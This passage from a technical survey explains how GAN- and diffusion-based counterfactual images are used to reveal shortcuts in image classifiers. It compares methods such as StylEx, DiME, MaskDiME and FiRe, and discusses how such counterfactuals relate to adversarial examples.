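The first term penalises outputs far from the target, and the second penalises distance from the original, weighted by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too large, the best solution leaves the picture almost unchanged and keeps the old prediction. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) describes this form as common in earlier work, with many choices for $d$.

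The choice of $d$ matters. In the earlier four-pixel brightness example, two object pixels are at 0.9 and two background pixels are at 0.1, so the mean is 0.5. Suppose that the model classifies a picture as "day" when the mean is at least 0.6. If $d$ is the sum of squared changes, the closest "day" picture has every pixel raised by 0.1, which shows that the model uses overall brightness. If $d$ is the sum of absolute changes, raising one background pixel from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the same total change, 0.4, as raising every pixel by 0.1. The picture with one changed pixel seems to show that the model detects a spot in the corner.

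In a real network, a search over all pixels often ends in an adversarial example, whose changes people barely notice. The methods below therefore consider only images from a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images.

### Pictures from a list of numbers

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The discriminator judges whether a picture is a real photograph or a generated one. Training rewards the discriminator for being right and the generator for pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs.

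The possible codes form the generator's latent space, and moving a point in it usually changes the picture gradually. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, generated many portraits that a classifier labelled "smiling" and then picked new codes on the straight lines between pairs of those portraits' codes. The classifier also labelled 98% of the portraits generated from the new codes "smiling".

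A GAN only turns codes into pictures, so editing an existing photograph requires a third network, an encoder, that estimates the photograph's code.

### Editing along a chosen direction

Denton and colleagues wanted to know whether their smile classifier responded to things other than smiles. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. For an attribute such as "heavy make-up", they estimated the codes of 800 portraits with it and 800 without, and trained a linear classifier on 80% of these to separate the two groups. The attribute's direction $d_a$ is at right angles to the boundary between them. Adding a multiple of $d_a$ to a code gradually adds make-up to the face, and subtracting it takes make-up away. The effect on the smile classifier is the average change in its score:

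$$S=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d_a))-f(G(z))\big]$$

Here $G(z)$ is the image that the generator produces from code $z$. Opposite effects can cancel out. If make-up raises one face's score from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers another's from 0.7 to 0.5, the average change is zero. Denton and colleagues mention the average absolute change as an alternative.

The score changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and more strongly for faces the classifier was unsure about. In some examples the prediction flipped even though the mouth looked nearly the same. The classifier's errors on real photographs are consistent with these results. It wrongly labelled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without it.

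However, moving along the make-up direction sometimes also changed hair length or added or removed a beard, because these features are correlated in CelebA. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that a large $S$ may come from such side effects, and suggest asking people which differences they see between the pictures. Their method also needs labels for every attribute it tests, so it shares the main limitation of controlled transformations.

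### Following the classifier's score

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, removed the need to choose an attribute. They divided the range of the classifier's score into equal steps and trained a generator that receives an encoded picture together with the step it should reach. Three requirements guide the training:

- The result must look real to a discriminator.
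- The classifier must give it the requested score.
- Requesting the original score again must bring back the original picture.

A user can then turn the requested score up or down, like a knob, and watch what changes in the face.

To test whether counterfactual portraits expose a shortcut, the researchers trained one smile classifier on portraits in which everyone who smiled was a man, and another on portraits balanced by gender. They then used a gender classifier to measure how often a counterfactual portrait had a different gender from the original.

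| Smile classifier | Changed gender, when made to smile | Changed gender, when made not to smile |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased portraits | 12% | 35% |
| Trained on balanced portraits | 7% | 8% |

The shortcut is visible in the right-hand column but hardly in the other one. Crowd workers also had trouble seeing it in the portraits. Singla and colleagues asked them whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. For the biased classifier, they chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time, even though the question named the shortcut. They never chose it for the balanced classifier. The figure for the biased classifier is low partly because most of the portraits did not change gender. Singla and colleagues add that the difference is much clearer when the two classifiers' portraits are side by side, but a developer would usually have only one classifier.

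### How StylEx brings the classifier into the training

Editing a generated image to change the classifier's score changes everything the generator associates with that score at once, so a viewer who sees a wider smile, a stronger jaw and shorter hair cannot tell which of them affected the score. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx to change one property at a time. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN in which each layer uses many feature maps. The generator converts the latent code into many style coordinates, each of which adjusts one feature map. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) had found that single style coordinates often control a single visible attribute, such as part of the hair or clothing.

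An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to draw realistic pictures, whether or not they contain the details that a particular classifier uses. StylEx therefore includes the finished classifier $C$ in the generator's training. An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code, the software attaches the classifier's output $C(x)$ to it, and the generator rebuilds the photograph as $x'=G[E(x),C(x)]$. The training minimises

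$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rec}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}}=D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss from the discriminator, and the second is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the latent space smooth. The third penalises differences between $x'$ and $x$ in their pixels, perceived similarity and latent codes. The last compares the classifier's outputs for the two images.

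Suppose a classifier gives a leaf a 90% probability of being sick because of a small spot, and the rebuilt leaf lacks the spot. Few pixels differ, so the reconstruction term is small. If the classifier's answer falls to 50%, though, the last term is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

and it drops to zero only when the answers match again. Training thus puts pressure on the generator to draw the spot, or at least something that has the same effect on the classifier.

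### Ranking the style coordinates

A search procedure called AttFind then looks for the style coordinates that affect the classifier's score. It takes pictures that the classifier does not assign to class $y$, moves each coordinate up and down in each picture, and records how much the score for $y$ changes. It puts the coordinate with the largest average increase at the top of a list, sets aside every picture on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards coordinates that raise the score whether they are moved up or down.

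The invented numbers below show how much the "dog" score of four cat pictures rises when one coordinate changes.

| Coordinate | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pupil width | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Fur colour | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

AttFind selects ear shape first. If an increase above 1 counts as large, it then sets cats 1 and 2 aside. For the other two cats, the average increase is 2 for fur colour and 0 for pupil width, so AttFind selects fur colour second and the search ends. This keeps the list short and varied, but it omits pupil width, which the classifier also responds to. A shortcut that affects the same pictures as a stronger, legitimate cue could be left out in the same way.

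Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to classifiers with at least 95% accuracy and counted how many of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures changed class when they altered up to ten coordinates. They compared it with two versions trained without the classifier. One still ranks coordinates with AttFind, and the other uses the older ranking by Wu and colleagues, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) still uses the flip rate, the share of counterfactual images that get the intended new prediction, alongside measures of similarity and realism.

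| Classifier | Older ranking, ordinary GAN | AttFind, ordinary GAN | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns use the same kind of generator, so the gap between them comes from the ranking. The properties that best distinguish two classes in the generator are often not the ones that change the classifier's score. Including the classifier in the training made little difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and wild cats, where the classes differ in subtler details. For cats and dogs, changing ten coordinates rarely changed the class, and it took 40 to change it for 94% of the pictures, so a viewer who saw only the top few would learn a small part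 of what that classifier uses.

### What people recognised

Lang and colleagues ran two user studies with animations to test whether people could recognise the changes. In one, participants saw two animations of the same coordinate changing in different pictures, then chose which of two others showed the same change, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for the coordinates from the older ranking.

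In the other study, participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions of that coordinate shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of the coordinates from the older ranking. Participants who used the same word did not always describe the same change. For one coordinate of the age classifier, the supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists the answers "bigger glasses", "glasses become smaller" and "eyeglasses become narrow". The participants disagreed about how the glasses changed, perhaps because the animation ran in both directions.

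For the leaf classifier, participants matched the animations almost equally well for both rankings (92% and 91%), although the older ranking's coordinates changed the class of only 14.6% of the leaves. So people can easily recognise a change that has little effect on the classifier. In the studies, no participant had to predict the classifier's answer to a new picture or find a planted shortcut, as a developer would need to do.

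### Showing a property that has no place

StylEx can show things that a heatmap cannot. For the leaf classifier, the project page by Lang and colleagues labels the top attribute "base leaf color" and the next "rotten apex", which is decay at the tip. A heatmap could highlight the tip, but for colour it could at best highlight the leaf. Lang and Mosseri (2022) point out in *Introducing StylEx* that this would not show whether the leaf's colour or its shape mattered. In the StylEx animation, the leaf changes colour but keeps its shape while the score beside it changes.

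A style coordinate can capture a global property because it adjusts a feature map by the same factor everywhere. If the map is active only around the ears, only the ears change, and if it is active all over the picture, the whole picture changes. Wu and colleagues found that the 3,040 coordinates that control the conversion of feature maps into red, green and blue always changed the picture as a whole. A coordinate can therefore naturally correspond to a colour cast or a shift in brightness. If a classifier recognised owls by the dusk in their photographs, a suitable coordinate could darken a picture of a gull, leave the bird otherwise unchanged and raise the owl score. A background that darkened along with the bird would suggest that the classifier uses lighting rather than plumage.

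It is unknown how often this would work, because Lang and colleagues did not plant any cue of this kind. It seems more promising for colour than for grain or compression traces, because most viewers would not notice those change even if the generator reproduced them faithfully.

### Missing objects and mixed coordinates

A generator cannot change a feature that it never learned to draw. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau et al., 2019) compared photographs of churches with pictures from a GAN trained on them, and found that people, cars and fences took up much less of the generated pictures. The GAN mostly left these objects out instead of drawing them badly, so its pictures still looked good. If a generator left out the copyright tag on the horse photographs, no movement in its latent space could add or remove one, and its counterfactual images would not reveal the shortcut.

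The classifier term in StylEx's training addresses this objection, and the improvement on leaves and wild cats suggests that it helps. But training requires access to the classifier's internals and not just its outputs, which *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) calls white-box access, and every new classifier needs a new generator. The term also compares only the classifier's outputs, so a generator could satisfy it with a faint pattern that has the same effect on the score as the missing tag. That pattern would be an adversarial example in a realistic picture.

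*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves the classifier out, because counterfactual images that depend on a classifier inherit its shortcuts. It uses StyleGAN2 on medical images and exchanges only the features that distinguish one class from the other. This is sensible for showing how two groups of patients differ, but a developer looking for a classifier's shortcuts needs images that inherit them.

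Detail can also disappear before any edit, when the encoder and generator rebuild the photograph. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that an ordinary GAN reconstructed most real images poorly. In the study by Singla and colleagues, a face-recognition model still matched 85.3% of the portraits to the original person after changes to the smile, but only 72.2% after changes to age. A simple precaution is to compare the classifier's outputs for the original and the unedited reconstruction. If they differ, the reconstruction has lost or added something that the classifier uses.

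Mixed coordinates are harder to deal with. StylEx separates properties better than the directions used by Denton and colleagues, but any GAN learns from the combinations in its training pictures. If every owl photograph was taken at dusk, the generator has no examples of owls and dusk varying separately, and one coordinate may well change both. Shortcuts arise from this kind of link, so the method is probably weakest where a developer needs it most. Denton and colleagues suggest training the generator on a larger and more varied collection than the classifier's, which would help if that collection included owls in daylight.

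A visible change that accompanies a change in the classifier's score need not be its cause. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, call their explanations causal because changing a latent factor changes the classifier's output. The factor does have that effect, but viewers have to name what changed in the picture. If a factor both darkens the picture and smooths its grain, people will say "darker", even if the classifier responds only to the grain. A developer can test this by darkening the original photograph in ordinary software and checking whether the score still changes.

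## How do diffusion models produce counterfactual images?

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. Diffusion models mostly avoid this because developers train them on pictures alone and use the classifier only when editing a particular picture, so one diffusion model can serve many classifiers. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models as the dominant approach to counterfactual images.

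### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Let $x_0$ be a clean picture with pixel values between −1 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be random noise of the same size, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noisy picture at step $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, which is often step 1,000. A neural network called the denoiser receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the denoiser to remove it a little at a time.

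The denoiser's prediction $\bar\epsilon$ also gives a direct estimate of the clean picture:

$$\bar x_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

If a pixel has the value 0.8, $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ and the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is $0.8\cdot 0.8-0.6\cdot 0.5=0.34$. If the denoiser predicts noise of −0.4, the estimate of the clean pixel is $(0.34+0.24)/0.8=0.725$. At high noise levels the estimate is blurry, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one and the best prediction is their average.

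### Steering the denoising with a classifier

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced DiME, the first method to use this process for counterfactual images, in 2022. Weng, Pegios and colleagues, in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, summarise how it works:

1. Add noise to the original picture up to an intermediate step $\tau$, which leaves part of the picture recognisable.
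2. Denoise the current noisy picture all the way to a clean one, without any guidance. The classifier needs this clean version because it learned from clean pictures.
3. Compute a gradient on the clean version that points towards the target class and back towards the original.
4. Go back to the noisy picture, denoise it by one step, and shift the result according to the gradient. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

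The gradient in step 3 combines three terms:

$$\nabla=\lambda_c\nabla L_{\mathrm{class}}+\lambda_p\nabla L_{\mathrm{perc}}+\lambda_1\nabla L_1$$

$L_{\mathrm{class}}$ is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. $L_{\mathrm{perc}}$ compares the two pictures' features in another network, and $L_1$ adds up the absolute pixel differences. Step 4 replaces $\mu(x_t)$, the average picture that the denoiser would produce next, with $\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\nabla$, where $\Sigma(x_t)$ is the variance of that next picture.

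Step 2 makes DiME slow. On portraits, DiME usually starts at step 60 of 200, so the inner run takes 60 denoising steps the first time, 59 the second and so on, for a total of 1,830 per attempt. Weng and colleagues found that DiME took just over 12 hours to process 1,000 small portraits.

FastDiME replaces the inner run with the one-step estimate $\bar x_t$, which reduced the time to 36 minutes, about 20 times faster. It also uses a mask to keep the edit small, which raises the time to 46 minutes. The mask marks the pixels where the estimate differs clearly from the original, and FastDiME resets the rest to their original values. It applies the mask only in the second half of the process, because the earlier estimates are too blurry.

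### Testing for a shortcut that somebody has named

FastDiME can also change a suspected shortcut instead of the prediction. Pacemakers, for example, are common in patients with heart disease, so a classifier for enlarged hearts might rely on them. Weng and colleagues train a separate classifier to recognise pacemakers and use its gradient to guide the edit. The edit removes the pacemaker from X-rays that have one and adds one to X-rays that don't. They then run the suspected classifier $f$ on both versions of all $n$ pictures and compute the mean absolute difference:

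$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}})\big|$$

To check the test, they made three versions of the training data, each with a different strength of link between shortcut and label. In the strongest version, every picture with the condition contained the shortcut and no other picture did. In the middle version, 75% of pictures with the condition and 25% of the others contained it. In the balanced version, 50% of each group did. The table shows the mean absolute difference for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on each version.

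| Task | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, X-ray | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, portrait | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Within each row, the difference grows with the strength of the planted link, as it should, but the values are not comparable between rows. The chest-drain classifier with the strongest possible bias scored 0.13, about the same as the pacemaker classifier with no planted bias, so a developer with a single finished classifier would not know whether 0.13 is high.

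The signed differences are more informative for pacemakers. In the most biased classifier, removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. In the balanced classifier, both averages were within 0.02 of zero, so the individual changes behind its 0.12 mostly cancelled out. Those changes may be side effects of the edit, which Weng and colleagues admit can alter more than the shortcut.

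Like the controlled transformations, this method requires someone to name the shortcut first, but it also requires labelled examples of the shortcut. The generator may also have learned that pacemakers and large hearts go together, so removing a pacemaker may also shrink the heart. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease. They designed FastDiME for localised shortcuts, and suggest that extra loss terms or different settings could extend it to global ones.

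### Moving masks and the usual scores

MaskDiME chooses the masked area more precisely than earlier methods, using the classifier's gradient at each step to pick the pixels that may change. These are the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for smiles and the top 10% for other tasks, plus a small margin. The area can move from step to step, for instance to follow a mouth as it widens. Guo and colleagues report that MaskDiME is over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME.

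*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the picture once, then corrects it up to 15 times at that same noise level instead of stepping through successive levels. For each correction, a newer type of generator predicts a sharp, clean picture in one step. The process stops once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 85%. FiRe made 1,000 portrait edits in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time on the same hardware, but each dataset first needs its own generator, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors.

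Researchers usually compare such methods on validity, realism and closeness to the original. Validity is the flip rate. They measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features for the edited pictures with those for real ones, and is 0 if the statistics match. Measures of closeness include pixel differences, the similarity of the two faces as measured by a face-recognition network, and the number of labelled attributes that changed. The table gives the published results for changing smiles in CelebA portraits.

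| Method | Flip rate | FID (lower is better) | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 0.73 | 3.72 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 0.76 | 3.12 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 2.78 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.71 |

The gains are large outside portraits too. MaskDiME flipped 99.7% of ImageNet pictures between "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, and "zebra", while FastDiME flipped 14% and DiME flipped none. Turning a horse into a zebra requires adding stripes, so a current method can evidently produce at least a coarse texture.

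None of these scores measures whether the pictures reveal a shortcut. A method can reach a 100% flip rate with changes that no viewer would understand. FID also has a flaw that Guo and colleagues acknowledge: regions the edit leaves alone improve the score, so an exact copy of every original would get a perfect FID. In their tests, the same method had an FID of 15.94 without masks and 0.71 with them, and part of that improvement must come from copying everything outside the mask. Split FID, a variant, reduces the problem by comparing the edited pictures from one half of the data with the real pictures in the other half.

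A correct explanation can get a poor closeness score. Guo and colleagues measured how much the edits vary between repeated runs, and DiME's varied far more than MaskDiME's (0.214 against 0.040). They discount this because DiME often alters the background, which they consider irrelevant. If a classifier relies on the background, though, a developer needs to see edits that alter it. Another common score measures whether attributes change together as they do in the training data. That suits realistic portraits, but a shortcut is itself a correlation in the training data, and a tester wants to break it.

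Guo and colleagues say that methods of this kind generally lack ground truth, since nobody has recorded what the right counterfactual image would be. Planting a shortcut provides that ground truth, as in the pacemaker experiment.

### Editing named concepts

Another approach edits images through a list of concepts. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) add a layer to the denoiser that predicts labelled attributes such as "smiling" or "young". A user switches one attribute on or off, and the denoiser generates the image to match. The gradient of a separate classifier only determines which regions may change.

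For smiles, the average pixel difference from the original was 31% lower than with L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that follows the classifier's gradient, but the flip rate was also slightly lower (97.9% compared with 99.8%). L-DVCE sometimes drew glowing teeth.

The two methods differed much more when the researchers tried to add beards to women's faces, a rare combination in CelebA. L-DVCE flipped the classifier's prediction for 74.8% of these pictures. The concept method flipped it for only 1.3%, because it mostly left the faces unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues see this as faithfulness to the data. It is a serious weakness in a shortcut test, because a generator that does not produce an owl in daylight cannot be used to test whether the classifier relies on dusk.

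Disentangled diffusion autoencoders (DiDAE) use a pretrained encoder such as CLIP instead of a fixed list of labels. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced the method in January, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, extended it in October. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in that space, each ideally standing for one property, and $c_k$ is the amount of property $k$ in the picture. An edit moves one amount to the largest or smallest value $c'_k$ found in a validation set:

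$$z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k$$

A diffusion model trained to generate images from such lists then generates one from $z'$. The method needs no gradients, and the October paper reports a speed-up of up to 2,000 times over the state of the art.

The dictionary also reduces the need to name the shortcut in advance. Bender and colleagues fit a simple weighted sum that imitates the classifier, using as few directions as possible. They then edit images along each of these directions and run the actual classifier on the results. They count a flip only if the classifier's answer changes and re-encoding the edited image confirms that the intended property changed. They rank the directions by these flips to produce a short list for a person to inspect.

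They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP. A legitimate feature of the car body ranked first, followed by rail tracks with 40 confirmed flips. The ranking also included graffiti, a shortcut that earlier researchers had reported for freight cars. The edited pictures showed that the automatic label "tracks" was imprecise, because the edit produced a central view down a receding track rather than adding rails anywhere in the image. After one round of retraining with the edited pictures, accuracy averaged over groups with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The first author judged which directions were shortcuts, so it is unknown how well an outsider would do.

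### Which properties can change?

Noising erases a picture's fine texture long before its large-scale colour and brightness, which limits what methods like DiME can show. Texture disappears first because the noise has the same average energy at every spatial frequency, whereas ordinary photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

FiRe mixes the picture and the noise as $(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$, so a wave of strength $s$ is $s(1-t)/t$ times as strong as the noise. In an invented grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels, for example, a fine wave in an animal's fur has a strength of 0.5, and a broad band of shading has a strength of 10. If the mean brightness is 0.3, its component has a strength of $0.3\cdot 256\approx 77$, because it adds up over all the pixels. In the table, the first three columns after the noise share show these factors, and the last two show what Zeng, Guo and colleagues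 measured when they changed smiles in portraits of this size.

| Noise share $t$ | Fur | Shading | Mean brightness | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 40 | 307 | 87.3% | 5.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 15 | 115 | 99.9% | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 51 | 99.9% | 8.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 19 | 99.9% | 12.6 |

With a noise share of 0.2, too much of the original face remains and more than a tenth of the edits fail. Higher shares let the generator redraw the mouth, but also much else. At the 0.4 that FiRe uses, the fur is weaker than the noise, but the mean brightness is still 115 times as strong as the noise, so the denoiser can recover it almost exactly and will tend to reproduce it. The noise share would have to exceed 0.987 to hide the mean brightness.

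*Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin et al., 2023) describes a related problem in image generation. Common noise schedules never completely remove the picture, so the generator learns to take the brightness from the remaining trace and has trouble producing very dark or very bright pictures. This seems to imply that a counterfactual image will change in overall brightness or colour cast only if the classifier's gradient pushes it that way at every step, against the terms that penalise distance from the original.

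Grain has the opposite problem, because the generator redraws it to look like its training pictures whether or not the classifier uses it. If a classifier recognised owls by the noise of an old camera, noising and denoising alone might change its answer, and readers would wrongly attribute the change to the visible part of the edit. As with a GAN's reconstructions, comparing the classifier's outputs before and after an unguided run would reveal this. Masks reduce the problem, because they restore the original grain outside the edited area.

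However, masks make global cues harder to show. The earlier classifier that says "day" at a mean brightness of 0.6 or more has the same gradient at every pixel, so choosing the pixels with the largest gradients is arbitrary. If a picture is 0.5 everywhere and the mask covers 10% of it, turning the masked area completely white raises the mean only to 0.55, and the answer stays "night". With a mask of 20%, the share FiRe uses for pacemakers before adding a margin, the mean just reaches 0.6. A viewer who saw the resulting white patch would probably conclude that the classifier responds to bright objects. This is an inference from how the masks work, not an experimental result.

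An experiment by Bender and colleagues comes close to testing it. In their artificial Square dataset, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, but in 98% of the training pictures the brightness of the background predicts the label. They counted a flip in the classifier's answer as non-adversarial only if it wasn't specific to one network. In the January paper, this means that a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, must change its answer too. The gain is the share of the classifier's remaining error that disappears after retraining with the counterfactual images.

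| Method | Non-adversarial flips | Gain | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 8.0% | 69.1% | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | 6.9% | 66.3% | 2.4 |
| SCE | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 81.9% | 77.0% | 47.8 |

DiME and FastDiME rarely produced a genuine flip. Bender and Morik attribute this to the rough gradients of ordinary classifiers, which make it hard to find meaningful changes to features that occupy many pixels. Masks can't be the main reason, because DiME doesn't use them. SCE, an older method from the same group, did best. It first trains a smoother copy of the classifier.

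These figures need some caution because they depend heavily on the set-up. In the January paper, DiME had a gain of zero, FastDiME had a gain of 8.8%, and SCE's flip rate was only 36%. The flip rates of DiME and FastDiME were low both times. DiDAE also had an advantage on this dataset, since its encoder had learned to output the brightness of the background, among other known factors. With an ordinary encoder, a property that $z$ does not capture stays in a separate noise code, which Bender and colleagues say carries pose, layout and texture, among other things. An edit along the dictionary's directions would then leave a texture shortcut unchanged.

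Even the Square background is not a fully global cue, because the square and its background occupy different pixels. Bender and colleagues say that SCE's mechanisms for keeping edits small and varied stop working when a global feature, such as a colour cast over a whole photograph, overlaps the others.

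## When is a counterfactual image only an adversarial example?

Developers who make counterfactual images to understand a classifier and attackers who make adversarial examples to fool one both search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The formula given earlier for counterfactual images, which balances distance from the target output against distance from the original picture, also describes a standard attack. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell noticed this when they proposed counterfactual explanations, and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

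### How an invisible change flips a prediction

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, one for each pixel and colour channel. Suppose that each input lies between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255, which is one grey level, and that a classifier's score is a weighted sum in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now raise each input with a positive weight by one grey level and lower each input with a negative weight by one. A single input moves the score by only 0.00004, but all the effects add up:

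$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\frac{1}{255}\approx 5.9$$

If the probability of the class is $e^S/(1+e^S)$, raising the score $S$ from −2.95 to 2.95 raises the probability from 5% to 95%, yet nobody would see the difference between the two pictures. If each input instead moved up or down by one level at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.015.

A method for counterfactual explanations finds nearly the same change as an attack here. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out the solutions for linear scores. Let $w$ be the list of weights, $m$ the gap between the current and the desired score, and $\lambda$ the weight on squared distance. The method of Wachter and colleagues then changes the input by

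$$\delta=\frac{m}{\lambda+\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The DeepFool attack uses the same formula without $\lambda$. In the example, $\|w\|^2$ is about 15.05, so closing a gap of 5.9 takes a change of one grey level per input. With $\lambda=1$, the change is 6% smaller. The two methods become identical as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The paper gives a positive value of $\lambda$ at which they match exactly, but this does not follow from its formula.

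Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on real data about people's incomes and about criminal defendants. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The methods either follow the classifier's gradient or search the latent space of a generator. The rankings of attacks and counterfactual methods of the same type had correlations between 0.90 and 1.00, while the correlation for methods of different types was as low as 0.63. The choice of search space therefore mattered more than whether the method was meant to attack or explain. The data were tables with few columns, and the study included no images.

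### A difference in kind or in use?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in whether the changes mean anything to people. "Your salary would have to be higher" is an explanation because people know what a salary is, while a list of 150,528 pixel changes means nothing to them. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret their hidden layers.

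Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. He points out that attackers have also fooled classifiers that work on tables with meaningful columns, and that other researchers have made meaningful counterfactual images without interpreting any hidden layer. In his view, the two differ by definition, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only has to receive a different prediction. He gives the example of a digit classifier that is always right. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because changing a 3 into a 9 would change its prediction.

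The argument shows that the concepts differ, but it doesn't help a developer find shortcuts. If a classifier recognises owls by the dusk in their photographs, the most informative counterfactual image is a darkened gull that the classifier labels as an owl. That image is misclassified, and if the darkening is slight, it meets Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. He accepts that misclassification is desirable when the aim is to find bugs.

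Freiesleben's other criterion is closeness. An adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original for the attacker's purpose, while a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different prediction, because a more distant one may include irrelevant changes. If a loan applicant needs only a higher salary but the explanation also changes her gender, she will wrongly conclude that her gender mattered. For images, the closest input measured in pixel values usually differs invisibly from the original, so any visible counterfactual would be an imperfect version of that input. Freiesleben suspects that distance measures with little conceptual justification are partly to blame, but leaves it as an empirical question whether a better measure would produce fewer adversarial examples.

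Researchers who make counterfactual images restrict the search so that it cannot end in an invisible change, rather than waiting for a better measure. They do this in three main ways.

### Guidance from a robust classifier

Small changes to a picture rarely fool an adversarially robust classifier, usually because its developers trained it on pictures altered to fool it, with the correct labels. Editing a picture by following this classifier's gradient alters recognisable parts of objects. Robust classifiers are less accurate, though, so the classifier a developer wants to examine is usually not robust.

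Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, examine the ordinary classifier and borrow the gradient of a robust one. When they guided a diffusion model with only the gradient of an ordinary network, a Swin transformer, the pictures hardly changed. They therefore combine the two gradients with a cone projection. Let $v$ be the ordinary classifier's gradient and $r$ the robust classifier's, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method follows $r$. Otherwise it follows the direction closest to $r$ that is still within 30° of $v$:

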